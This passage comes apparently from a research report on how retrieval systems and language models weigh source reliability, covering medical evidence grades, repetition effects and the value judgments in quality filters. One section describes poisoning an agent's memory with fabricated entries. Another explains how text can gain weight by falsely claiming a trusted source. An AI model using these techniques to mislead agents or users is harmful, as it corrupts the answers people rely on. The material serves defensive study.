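| 6 | 35.9% | 45.4% | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities, even when bad sources outnumbered good ones. This worked because the bad sources rarely agreed. Each picked at random from nine wrong answers, so with six bad sources the right answer averaged about 2.0 votes per question and each wrong answer about 0.4. If all six had repeated the same wrong answer, as often happens with popular misinformation, that answer would have received more than three votes and usually won.

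The system also worked fairly well on three real sources. Using Google News coverage, it estimated that 17.5% of one politician's fact-checked claims were true, compared with the fact-checkers' 16.5%. It estimated 54% instead of 61% for a second politician, and 66% instead of 74% for an X account that posts breaking news. News outlets often report on politicians' claims, which makes cross-checking easier. Hwang and colleagues expect more difficulty with specialized topics, which have fewer sources to compare, and many medical questions are of this kind.

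Querying every source separately would take many language model calls on the open web, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down its list until it has four relevant answers. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

### Putting the grade in the prompt

A retrieval system can also give the model each document's grade and leave the weighting to the model. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) called this credibility-aware generation in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. They put a credibility level of high, medium or low before each document. Each level was the lower of two grades, one for the document's relevance, reduced if the document was old, and one for the source's reliability. A new and highly relevant article from an unreliable source would therefore get "low".

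The most relevant test was a news quiz with 480 multiple-choice questions. In its hardest version, three of every four articles were fakes that language models had written to support a wrong answer, and all of the fakes had the reliability level "low".

| Model | No levels | Levels in the prompt | Levels, after training to use them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
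| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.0% | 27.9% | not tested |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1% | 40.8% | not tested |

Without training, the credibility levels helped ChatGPT a lot but made the largest Llama model much worse. The training used about 15,000 examples with explanations that referred to the documents' credibility. Some of the gain from 17.9% to 44.2% had nothing to do with credibility, because a 7B model trained on similar data without levels or explanations scored 32.9%, more than half of the way to 44.2%. The best trained model, based on Mistral 7B, reached only 61.3%, even though every fake document had the correct level.

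The other six datasets provide little evidence about reliability, because the levels reflected only relevance in five of them and relevance and date in the sixth. Pan and colleagues also report that their trained 7B model did better than other models that never saw the low-credibility documents. This suggests that labelling such documents is better than discarding them, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the training. All of these models are now far behind the best, and newer ones may respond to these labels differently.

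### Medical systems that use evidence levels

Medical researchers have since built retrieval systems that take their reliability levels from evidence pyramids. These systems' scores are easy to compare with those of ordinary retrieval, but each system also differs from ordinary retrieval in several other ways.

#### Med-R²

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R²*, built a system that searches 1.09 million research papers, Wikipedia entries, books and guidelines. It rewrites the question in medical language, ranks documents by relevance, and then reranks the best ones with the formula

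score = (10 − e) × g × (1 + u)

- e is the evidence level, from 1 for systematic reviews to 9 for the weakest evidence.
- g is the probability that the document is of a kind that suits the question. A question about how to do something, for example, calls for a description of steps.
- u is usefulness. It measures how much a small model's prediction of a reference answer improves when the model reads the document.

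If two documents contradict each other, the system drops the one with the weaker evidence level.

Numbering the levels from 1 to 9 also sets the ratios between their weights, which a pyramid does not specify. Level 1 counts only an eighth more than level 2, while level 8 counts twice as much as level 9. In the 150 updated Cochrane reviews, the only clear difference between GRADE ratings was between the top grade and the rest, which suggests nearly the opposite pattern.

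The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model averaged 56.7% over nine tests without documents, 63.1% with ordinary retrieval and 70.0% with Med-R². It averaged 66.2% with a rival medical retrieval system and 68.4% when fine-tuned on medical questions.

Lu and colleagues also added the parts of Med-R² to ordinary retrieval one at a time. The reranker helped most, raising the 70B model's average on five tests from 70.6% to 75.1% and an 8B model's from 48.4% to 56.3%. But they switched on evidence level, document type and usefulness together, so the experiment can't show how much evidence level contributed.

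Usefulness may explain much of the gain. The reference answers came from a 72B model that the team had fine-tuned on training questions from three of the tests. The reranker therefore favored documents that supported this larger model's answers. The 8B model's results fit this explanation.

| Test | Had the 72B model trained on its questions? | Ordinary retrieval | With reranker | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
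| US medical exam | Yes | 55.8% | 68.6% | 12.8 |
| Chinese medical exam | Yes | 59.4% | 75.7% | 16.4 |
| MedMCQA | Yes | 35.9% | 43.8% | 7.9 |
| PubMedQA | No | 47.1% | 50.0% | 2.9 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | No | 43.5% | 43.8% | 0.2 |

It is hard to see why evidence levels would help so unevenly, particularly as PubMedQA's questions are about research findings. The larger models' gains don't follow this pattern as clearly, so it remains unclear whether the evidence levels produce the gains. Running the reranker with every document set to the same evidence level would answer this.

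#### Med-R³

In *Med-R³*, an overlapping team (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used evidence levels to train models rather than to rank documents. The models learned to search a medical library while reasoning, through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and training strengthens those that earn higher rewards. In the second of three stages, another model, DeepSeek-V3, assigned each retrieved document a level e from 1 to 6, and the reward included the average of 7 − e. A systematic review earned 6 points and an expert's opinion 1, which rewarded searches that found reviews. During testing, each search returned the five most relevant documents, whatever their evidence level.

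This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on nine tests from 28.7% to 56.0%. Supervised training on worked solutions gave 43.9%, and the best alternative reinforcement-learning method gave 50.0%.

When the team removed the reward for evidence level, the average score fell from 56.0% to 54.2%. This drop is about a third of the system's lead over the best rival, and it is the most direct sign from the three medical systems that grading evidence helps. The score fell by 3.8 points on a set of difficult clinical cases but by only 0.5 on the US medical exam.

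The team ran this comparison on one model and reported one score per setting, so a difference of 1.8 points could be partly noise. Removing any part of the reward also changes how training proceeds, so a better control would keep the reward but shuffle the levels among the documents. If the model then did just as well, the levels themselves could not have caused the gain.

#### META-RAG

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, came closer to GRADE's own steps. For each medical exam question, their system retrieves 15 articles from a collection of more than four million and checks them in three ways:

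- Reliability: an article gets 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more if it is recent. A language model also answers three questions about its methods, covering matters such as randomization and blinding.
- Heterogeneity: a language model records whether each article supports or opposes each possible answer. The system can drop an article that adds too much disagreement, unless its reliability score is high enough.
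- Applicability: a language model compares the article's patients, treatments and outcomes with those in the question.

These checks resemble GRADE's judgments about risk of bias, inconsistency and indirectness. But unexplained disagreement makes GRADE raters less certain, while META-RAG is designed to remove the disagreement before the model answers.

Suppose eight articles support an answer and two oppose it. META-RAG scores each supporting article 1 and each opposing article 0, then measures the variance of the scores. Ignoring sampling error, the variance is 0.178. Removing an opposing article lowers it to 0.111, while removing a supporting article raises it to 0.194, so the articles at risk of being dropped are always those in the minority. If all eight supporting articles relied on one flawed trial, the system might drop the two that could have exposed the flaw, leaving the model with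 a false consensus.

The table shows accuracy on 300 questions from the US medical exam. Sun and colleagues tried four settings and emphasized the best one, but the average is also informative.

| Model | No articles | Random articles, best setting | META-RAG, best setting | META-RAG, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.7% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.6% | 44.5% | 52.0% | 48.6% |
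| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 40.5% | 34.0% | 43.0% | 41.4% |

Sun and colleagues report an improvement of up to 11.4 percentage points, from 32.6% to 44.0% for the Llama model. More than half of that gain came from avoiding the harm that random articles did. Compared with using no articles, META-RAG's average ranged from 1 point worse to 3 points better. With 300 questions, each individual score has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. META-RAG also applied all three checks together, so the comparison can't show how much the score for publication type added.

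### Grades assigned by models

None of these three systems produces a GRADE rating, because they grade individual documents instead of a body of evidence. Language models could try to make the full set of GRADE judgments, but their agreement with people has varied widely even on risk of bias alone. Researchers should also compare models with panels, because agreement with one person is a limited test. If a single rater's reliability is 0.5, roughly what studies of GRADE suggest, even a model that always gave the consensus grade would have a correlation of only about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5) with that rater. Its correlation with the average of four such raters would be about 0.9.

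A harder test is whether a model's grades predict which findings last. Researchers could have a model grade the original versions of Cochrane reviews and then compare the grades with the updates, as Djulbegovic and colleagues did with human grades. They would need updates published after the model's training data ended, because otherwise the model might have seen the outcome in training.

Commercial medical search services are also moving in this direction. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search service for doctors, introduced EvidenceGrade in July 2026. Any such product needs both tests, because a grade that looks authoritative could mislead doctors more than no grade would.

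For many questions, a retrieval system could look up a grade that human reviewers have already published. Matching a published review to the user's question is probably easier than grading the evidence from scratch, and a doctor could check the match.

### Ranking an agent's memory

AI agents often keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier tasks that they search before acting. In an experiment from August 2026, fabricated entries made up only 1.2% of the store but cut accuracy from 0.85 to 0.30. Ranking entries by provenance (where each one came from) recovered part of the lost accuracy.

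A share as small as 1.2% can matter because retrieval selects entries by how well they match the task. In a store of 1,000 entries, 1.2% is 12 entries. If those 12 match a question better than the rest, they can fill all of the top five results.

Ranking by provenance works only if the trust labels are correct. Suppose the system labels nine of the 12 fabricated entries as untrusted but the other three as trusted. Those three can still fill three of the five places, and the wrong label is worse than no label because it ranks them above genuine entries of unknown origin.

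Agents can also create wrong labels by accident. If an agent reads an unreliable web page and saves a summary, the system may record the agent itself as the source and trust the note more than the page. A safer rule would give each note the lowest trust level of anything the agent used to write it. Many useful notes would then rank low, because agents read a lot of pages that nobody has graded.

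## Whether models act on what they are told about sources

A correct reliability grade in the prompt helps only if the model uses it. In earlier tests, adding credibility levels to the prompt helped ChatGPT but made a large Llama model perform worse. Experiments published in 2026 suggest some reasons. Models often respond more to how many times a claim appears than to who makes it, and some can identify the better source but still give it no more weight in their answers.

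### Which sources models favor

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 conflicting pairs. Each prompt showed two tables that disagreed, and the model had to choose between the two answers. Since the facts were invented, the model could not rely on anything learned in training.

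The team ran each prompt without sources and then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users. They measured how far this changed the probability of an answer:

preference = P(answer | sources shown) − P(answer | no sources shown)

All the models favored a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 favored both government agencies and newspapers over both kinds of individual. The ranking that best represented all the models put government first, newspapers second and individuals last. This ranking is a plausible default, but it rests entirely on source type, because the prompts contained no evidence that the agencies had been right more often.

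Asking a model which source is more credible is an imperfect way to predict its behavior. Its stated preference usually matched its choices between tables, but in 38 of 195 comparisons the two were significantly opposed.

### Repeated text

Repetition easily overturned the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency's table against a social media claim and presented the claim in three ways.

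| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift toward it |
| --- | --- |
| One user's table, printed twice | 30 points |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points |

Printing one user's table twice made all 13 models favor it over the government's. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. This is nearly the opposite of what Bayes' rule implies, since only an independent second report adds evidence. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the problem but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

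The team's remedy was to fine-tune a model to give the same answer with and without repetition. They kept one copy of Gemma 3 4B frozen and trained another to match its probabilities, minimizing

loss = 0.2 × D(frozen, no repeat ‖ trained, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(frozen, no repeat ‖ trained, repeat)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term preserves the model's original preferences and the second penalizes it for changing them when a table appears twice. Training used newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users.

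The training worked well when combined with an instruction to consider credibility. When government tables competed with unattributed ones, the repetition effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79%. The preference for government fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so about 72% of it remained. Against social media, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and a weak preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

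Schuster and colleagues tested the method on only one small model. It preserves a model's existing preferences whether or not they are sensible. It could also teach a model to disregard real confirmation from sources that reached the same answer independently, a case the study did not test.

News reports have a similar effect. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the claims when it saw one report and 71% when it saw three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate.

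Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the same note. It accepted 64% of the false claims when given a single report but none when given three reports with the note, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. A model that counted sources would have treated three reprints like one report.

Removing copies before the model sees them seems safer than telling the model that they are copies. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed four models only one report from each group of detected copies. The models then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies and at most about 4 points fewer of the truths. But text matching missed every copy that a language model had reworded. Checking for names and numbers absent from the earlier report caught 81% to 91% of these rewrites, depending on which model wrote them, but only 17% of real articles in which journalists had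 reworked a common source.

### Recognizing a better record and using it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models evidence of how reliable each source had been. In one of their 500 fictional scenarios, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The team then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. The history-swap effect is how much more often a model chooses an observer's answer when that observer has the better record. In separate prompts, the team asked the models which observer had the better record.

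The table shows some of the results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the better record | History-swap effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All six models could identify which observer had been more accurate. GPT-6 Sol always sided with that observer, while Qwen3.8-27B never changed its answer when the observers' accuracy records were swapped. A developer who checked only whether a model understood its reliability labels would have rated the two about equally.

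A score of 100 doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol gave the records the right weight, because the test measures the model's choices but not its confidence. Estimating each observer's reliability from the records, as in the museum example, gives 0.8 and 0.5, so with everything else equal, the better observer has an 80% chance of being right. A model that put the chance at 51% would also side with that observer every time. Zhang and colleagues also did not designate a correct answer for these questions.

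Models that made little use of one kind of information sometimes used another. GPT-5.4 barely responded to track records, but its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether two reports came from separate observations or the same one. In the same test, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by less than 1 point, although they shifted by 42 in a simpler comparison of two speakers. A label that works with one model may therefore not work with another.

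The team then tried to make three Qwen models use the records. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the history-swap effect from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Organizing the same facts by source made no significant further difference. Adding a general rule to the organized facts raised the effect by another 39 points in the first model and 47 in the second, to about 65 in both. The rule was to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events occurred, and it didn't favor either answer.

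The rule made almost no difference to how Qwen3.5-9B used track records, though the model gave more weight to whether reports had separate origins. Zhang and colleagues did not test the rule on models from other developers, so it is unclear whether it would help GPT-5.4.

Conversely, a model can contain information about reliability that it cannot report. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) examined 22 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. A simple linear method could recover the evidence grade of a clinical claim from every model's internal activity, but the grades the models stated were no better than chance. For models like these, the grade in a label should come from something other than the model's stated answer.

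### Claims of expertise

Labels can also influence models too much. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (September 2026), Ravikiran and Vohra audited four models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They added one sentence to each question, such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was a wrong answer. They then measured how often a model that had answered correctly without the sentence switched to X. Models switched in 41.1% of cases after the expert claim and in 12.5% after a claim that most people had chosen X. Ravikiran and Vohra also tested sentences that stated how often an unnamed source was correct.

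| Claimed source of the wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most people | 13% | 9% | 9% | 20% |
| A subject expert | 37% | 66% | 17% | 37% |
| A source correct 20% of the time | 3% | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| A source correct 50% of the time | 2% | 9% | 7% | 28% |
| A source correct 90% of the time | 20% | 59% | 10% | 26% |

Every model followed the unnamed expert more often than the source with a stated accuracy of 90%. Gemma and Claude followed the 90% source more often than one with a stated accuracy of 20%. Qwen followed both about equally often, and GPT-5.4 rarely followed either.

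Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. Across all four models, accuracy was 50% with an irrelevant sentence, 85% when the expert sentence named the right answer and 30% when it named the wrong one. The expert sentence would therefore raise overall accuracy if the expert were right more than about 36% of the time, as most real experts surely would be.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing authenticates the claim. Anyone who controls the text can therefore give it more weight by naming a trusted source. To prevent this, a retrieval system should write source labels from its own records and never accept a document's description of itself.

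Ravikiran and Vohra had the models answer without step-by-step reasoning and used one wording for each source. They also did not report how often the irrelevant sentence led a model to the same wrong option, so the smallest percentages in the table may be partly noise.

### Comparison with Bayes' rule

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (October 2026) measured whether such hints have the right amount of influence. They let three small models reason before answering and sampled hundreds of answers to each question to estimate how much a hint changed the odds of the answer it named. The hint "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" typically multiplied those odds by 11 in Qwen 3.5 2B and by 8 in Gemma 4 E2B. A professor's hint multiplied them by about 47 and 31, respectively.

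The team then replaced the dog with a predictor of stated accuracy. Each question had four options, and the prompt described the predictor as right with probability r and otherwise picking one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its prediction should multiply the odds of the option it picks by r / ((1 − r)/3), or 3r/(1 − r).

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
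| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 27.1 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54.0 | 6.8 |

A predictor with 25% accuracy is no better than guessing, so its prediction should have no effect, and one with 5% accuracy should make its chosen answer less likely. Qwen and Gemma both moved strongly toward the named answer in both cases. As accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct multiplier grows by a factor of about 360, while Qwen's grew by 4.3 and Gemma's by 1.5. Qwen was close to correct at 95%, but only because it also gave far too much weight to bad predictors.

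Warnings reduced the influence of hints but did not remove it. A hint attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the hinted answer by about half in both models. When the team put hints attributed to a professor or a dog in a mock retrieved passage and told the models not to rely on the passage, the odds still rose by a factor of 2.7 to 7.8. The models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could respond to explicit negative evidence. Guo and colleagues tested only models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters because their method needs many samples.

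Much stronger models can follow Bayes' rule closely when the prompt contains everything they need. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated exactly how strongly errors from the same source were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement within a source, while GPT-6 Luna, another small model, stayed too close to the starting odds.

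The experiment also shows why "same source" is an incomplete description. Three agreeing reports from one source should raise the probability from 50% to 65% if two of them are copies, 74% if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and 86% if their errors are unrelated. When errors were unrelated, telling the models to count each source only once made the two best models worse. They followed the instruction in every case and discarded useful reports, which put their answers off by about 21 percentage points (root mean square). Shao and colleagues supplied the true correlations, which a retrieval system would have to estimate.

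### What a label should state

A bare rank, such as "expert" or "high reliability", is the easiest label to write but probably the worst. It can change an answer a lot, but how much varies from model to model and has no clear connection with how often the source is right. A track record is better because it can be checked and, in principle, converted into a weight. It should include the kind of question it covers, because accuracy on one subject may not carry over to another.

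The basis of the grade matters too, since a model can't infer from the word "low" alone whether the trials were small or biased. But there is little evidence that models would use this information. In the nearest test, Zhang and colleagues varied whether a record showed all or only part of the identifier of the object in question. This changed the models' choices by only 1 to 15 points.

When a system retrieves several documents, the most important thing to add to each label is whether the document's evidence is independent of the others'. The label should identify the original observation, for example by a trial's registration number, so that software can group reports of the same trial before the model reads them. A useful label for one of the newspaper articles about apple cider vinegar might be "News report of one randomized trial of 120 people. The journal retracted the trial in September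 2025. Two other retrieved articles describe the same trial."

The prompt should also state how to use the labels. For example, *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) describes a system that sorts medical facts into three tiers and tells the model to base its answer mainly on the top tier, use the middle tier for support and present nothing from the bottom tier as a definite conclusion. If a model is too small to follow such rules, the developer can do the weighting in software and give the model only the result.

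None of the four main studies, by Schuster, Zhang, Ravikiran, Guo and their colleagues, gave models GRADE ratings or compared these kinds of label on the same documents. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how to design a fair test. Researchers would pair each question with correct updates and with plausible but false ones, vary dates and provenance separately from persuasive wording, and count how often the model changes its answer when it should and when it shouldn't. If a label increased both kinds of change equally, it would only have made the model easier to persuade.

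## The value judgments inside grades and filters

Even a label that states its basis depends on someone's decision about how much evidence is enough. Philosophers have debated since the 1950s whether scientists can make that decision from the evidence alone. The same question applies to medical grades, quality filters and training weights.

### The argument from inductive risk

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more evidence than someone testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers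 call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

A short calculation makes the argument precise. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, A the harm of accepting it if it is false, and B the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected harm of (1 − p)A and rejecting has an expected harm of pB, so accepting is better when

p > A / (A + B)

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the hypothesis only has to be more likely true than false to be accepted. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times as bad, its probability has to be above 0.99. Evidence can be used to estimate how probable the hypothesis is, but deciding how bad each mistake would be requires a judgment about harm.

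Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and leave the decision to accept it to others. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine, probably free of live virus, that a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. The same probability could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so no single verdict suits both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would wrongly rule out the batch for the vet.

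Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so the problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. For example, it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, where textbooks simply list laws.

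Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives what seems a stronger answer to Jeffrey, which is that scientists take inductive risks long before anyone calculates p. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study in which rats received dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978 for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumors. In 1990, seven pathologists couldn't agree and settled the doubtful cases by majority vote.

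When pathologists classify a doubtful rat liver slide, they risk needlessly strict regulation if they count it as cancer and harm to public health if they don't. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally keep these concerns from influencing the count, but the pathologists could recognize the two higher doses from other liver damage. A regulator who later reads the estimated risk can't see how the pathologists classified the doubtful slides. Douglas adds that scientists take the same kind of risk when they discard data as unreliable, which is similar to what a filter does.

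### Whether a weight leaves users a choice

Jeffrey's solution works only if the probability reaches the person who has to act on it. A retrieval system can display the probability so that each reader can decide whether it is high enough for their purpose. For example, a page might say that a herbal tea is safe in pregnancy, and the statement might have a 90% chance of being true. A pregnant reader might consider wrongly trusting the page 50 times as bad as wrongly dismissing it, so she would need a probability above 98% and should not rely on the page. Someone writing a pub quiz might consider the two mistakes equally bad and could use it.

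Developers set a pretraining filter before anyone uses the model, so the same choice applies to every reader. If a developer trying to minimize expected harm drops every page with less than a 90% chance of being accurate, they are treating keeping a false page as nine times as harmful as losing a true one. Few developers would state such a ratio, and quality scores aren't probabilities of accuracy, but someone still has to decide how many good pages to give up to remove a bad one.

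A weight between 0 and 1 is less final than deletion because the model still learns something from the page. But a user who gets an uncertain answer can't tell whether the uncertainty comes from the evidence or from the developer's weights, and can't undo the weights. Setting a training weight is an action, so it needs judgments about harm even according to some of Jeffrey's defenders, who hold that deciding how to act needs such judgments but deciding what to believe doesn't.

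Not every design choice in machine learning expresses a social value. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds some arguments to the contrary too hasty, because many choices can be justified by what helps an algorithm learn well. But Sterkenburg still concludes that putting those considerations into practice brings in other value judgments. Developers of a quality filter make such judgments when they choose what the model should learn well, for instance by picking a benchmark or a set of texts to treat as good.

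### Value judgments in GRADE

Guideline panels that use GRADE make a value judgment when they decide which outcomes are critical, and no trial can settle it for them. The overall grade for a recommendation is normally the lowest grade among the critical outcomes. When trials show with high certainty that a drug prevents strokes, but its effect on memory has low certainty, the overall grade is high if the panel calls only strokes critical and low if it calls memory critical too.

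Raters make another value judgment when they choose the smallest difference that matters. For example, randomized trials with no other problems might show that a treatment reduces the risk of a bad outcome by 2.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 4. The last column below represents the uncertainty as a bell curve, assuming no other knowledge about the treatment.

| Smallest benefit that matters | Does the interval cross it? | Grade for an important benefit | Chance that the true benefit is at least this large |
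| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 points | No | High | 99% |
| 1 point | Yes | Moderate | 92% |
| 2 points | Yes | Moderate | 61% |

A benefit of 0.2 percentage points means the treatment helps two people in a thousand. Most patients would probably care about that if the treatment were a cheap pill and the outcome were death. They might want a much larger benefit if the outcome were a mild rash or the treatment were surgery.

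The grade also depends on the choice of a 95% interval. An 80% interval for the same data runs from 1.1 to 3.4, which stays above 1 point, so raters who used it would not lower the grade. Rudner made a similar point about significance levels, which researchers usually choose by convention. A convention stops raters from picking an interval to suit themselves, but it applies the same tolerance for error whether the outcome is a rash or a death.

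Judging how serious a flaw is also leaves room for value judgments. Core GRADE allows a cut-off anywhere from 55% to 65% for the share of weight that flawed trials carry in the pooled result. If that share is 60%, two teams can follow the rules and still grade the same trials differently. A team has a reason to choose 55% if it worries more about recommending useless treatments than about withholding useful ones, and 65% if the reverse is true.

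GRADE's defenders can reply that it makes these choices visible. Rudner would have approved, since he thought objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgments, because judgments left to intuition can't be controlled. A reader who knows the interval and the threshold can easily substitute another threshold. The last column of the table goes further by giving percentages, which is roughly what Jeffrey wanted, although they account only for chance, not bias.

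Raters using a four-level scale still have to round. Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers can't avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. A rater whose confidence lies between "low" and "moderate" has to choose one, and can reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm.

### Who pays for the evidence

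Grades also depend on which trials exist, and that depends on who pays for them. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues found that company-funded studies of drugs and devices reported favorable results about 27% more often than other studies. Standard risk-of-bias ratings did not explain the difference. Possible reasons include weak comparison treatments, outcome measures that favor the product, and unpublished failures. Companies may also choose more promising treatments to test, in which case part of the difference would be legitimate.

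Other questions get few trials or none. Nobody can patent a balance class, so no company has much reason to spend millions testing one. Researchers often exclude pregnant women from drug trials, and they can't ethically assign people to smoke. GRADE can rate observational evidence higher when an effect is as large as smoking's, but most effects are much smaller.

A developer who turns grades into training weights would pass these gaps on to the model. Suppose a drug and an exercise program work equally well, and each has 100 accurate web pages. The drug has a high grade because its trials were large, and the program has a low grade because its trials were small. If the drug's pages get a weight of 1 and the program's get 0.5, pages about the drug would make up two-thirds of the weighted text. The grades would describe the evidence correctly, but the model might mention the drug more often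 only because a company could afford large trials.

Developers can reduce this problem by applying the weights only among pages that address the same question. They would then compare pages about the exercise program with each other and not with pages about the drug. A separate code for "no trials", like the Admiralty code's F, would also stop the absence of evidence from counting as evidence against a treatment.

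### Whose writing filters keep

Filters involve judgments about people as well as evidence, because the way people write depends on where they live and how they grew up. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The filter also failed to distinguish news outlets with good factual records from those with bad ones.

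In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose web pages filters remove. They collected 10.3 million website owners' descriptions of themselves and compared ten quality and English-language filters. Some quality filters selected mainly by subject, and some language filters missed English pages from certain parts of the world. The people most affected could be writing accurately, but about subjects or in varieties of English that the developers hadn't considered.

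Newer audits have looked at particular dialects and more recent corpora. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find African American Language in 12 collections of training text. Many African Americans speak this variety of English, which has its own consistent grammar.

| Collection | Share of documents classified as African American Language |
| --- | --- |
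| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| C4 without its list of banned words | 0.11% |
| C4 with the list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share of text classified as African American Language in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb, its source collection. Any preference for school subjects would cause part of that drop, since the dialect classifier also picks up song lyrics and social media posts. In a separate test on web text, 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove texts classified as African American Language than texts classified as White Mainstream English. Two of the other three used Wikipedia among their examples of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written mostly in mainstream English.

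The second test probably overstates the filters' dialect bias. It used texts that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language. But when native speakers checked texts from C4, they found features of the dialect in only 31% of those rated 80% to 90% likely, and in 23% of those rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names, and there may be good reason to filter those out. The African American Language texts were also shorter, with an average length of about 510, compared with 785 for the others.

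Simply keeping more of this text would not solve the problem either. Of the C4 texts in which native speakers recognized the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers in choosing sources, especially for medical and legal models, and adding the dialect to the benchmarks developers use to judge their filters.

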